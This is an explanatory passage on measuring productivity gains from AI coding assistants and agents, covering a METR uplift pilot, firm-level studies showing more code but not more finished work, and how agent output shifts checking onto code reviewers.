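*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 30 November 2026) pilots a design that avoids the main problems. Everyone works on the same task, so nobody can hold tasks back, and nobody has to work without AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active human time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

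The pilot compares two models, so it can't show how much time either saves over working by hand. Checking was also unusually easy in this task, since a participant could run the script and see how long it took. A model that helps people try more ideas will help most when they can test each idea quickly. Its advantage could easily be smaller on a job like the billing fix, where a wrong change can pass the tests.

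### Checking that falls on colleagues

METR timed individual developers, but in most companies a colleague reviews code before the team merges it. An agent can save its user time while adding to the reviewer's work, and company-wide data suggest that this is common.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, describes records that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. The records alone don't show that AI caused the increases. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in which AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180%, but projects by only 50%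 and releases by 30%.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) traced the loss to code review. They used records of about 300 million events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records show when engineers saved code and opened pull requests, how reviews went, and when the firm finished a piece of work.

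Firms adopted AI tools at different times, which allowed a staggered difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose one firm adopts a coding agent in June and its pull requests rise by 30% by December, while those at firms without an agent rise by 10%. The method attributes the 20-point difference to the agent. This is valid only if pull requests would have grown at similar rates at all of these firms without the agent. Chen and Stratton argue that much of the difference in timing came from security reviews, legal approval and pilot projects, which take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. That is plausible, but a firm could also buy agents as part of a wider reorganization that itself changes its output.

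| Effect of adoption on | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

Agents had statistically significant effects on all three measures, but assistants had a significant effect only on commits. The estimates cover everyone at a firm that adopted a tool, including people who rarely used it, so the effect on regular users was probably larger.

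Finished work did not increase by as much. Chen and Stratton counted the issues that firms resolved and the larger projects that they completed. An issue is resolved once its code is in use. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were not statistically significant, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 12%. Firms may have been finishing as many issues as before, but bigger ones, so the researchers trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

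Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code needed revision. Longer reviews can cancel out the gain from producing more code. Suppose a team opens 100 pull requests a week and its reviewers spend 30 minutes on each, which takes all of the 50 hours they have. With agents, the team opens 123 a week and each takes 33 minutes to review, so reviewing them all would take almost 68 hours. If the reviewers still have only 50 hours, they get through 91, fewer than before, and the queue grows by 32 a week.

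The firms could have hired more reviewers or moved people from writing code to checking it. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, although their estimate for engineers was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Better agents could also ease the review bottleneck by producing code that needs fewer revisions, but the data end before the strongest models of 2026 came out.

The delegation model helps explain why a bottleneck can form even when every developer acts sensibly. Suppose an agent's user can spend half an hour on a check that finds 80% of failures. The code then goes to a colleague, who reviews it whether or not the user has checked it and finds 80% of the remaining failures. Repairing a failure takes two hours. If the colleague finds it, the user spends an extra half hour on the exchange and the colleague loses an hour. If neither finds it, the company loses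 20 hours.

For the company, the user's own check is worthwhile once the agent fails on more than 13% of jobs. This threshold is higher than the 3.5% for a developer working alone because the colleague's review also catches some failures. But if the user counts only her own time, a failure she misses takes her two hours on average, with two and a half hours if the colleague sends it back and none if it gets through. A failure she finds herself also takes two hours. Checking therefore never saves her time, however often the agent fails, and she has good reason to send the code on unread.

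The colleague is also in a worse position to check the change because she did not write the request, watch the run or see the plan. She has to work out what the change was for before she can judge it. The user could save her much of that work by testing the change first and attaching evidence, such as a record showing that a test customer paid once after switching plans.

A team can't tell from review times alone whether it has solved the problem, because reviewers can shorten the queue by reading less. Felder and colleagues cite research in which people who repeatedly saw pull requests from agents began approving more of them and commenting less on individual lines. If reviewers at the firms in the Harvard study do the same, review times will fall and more code will reach customers, whether or not the code has improved.
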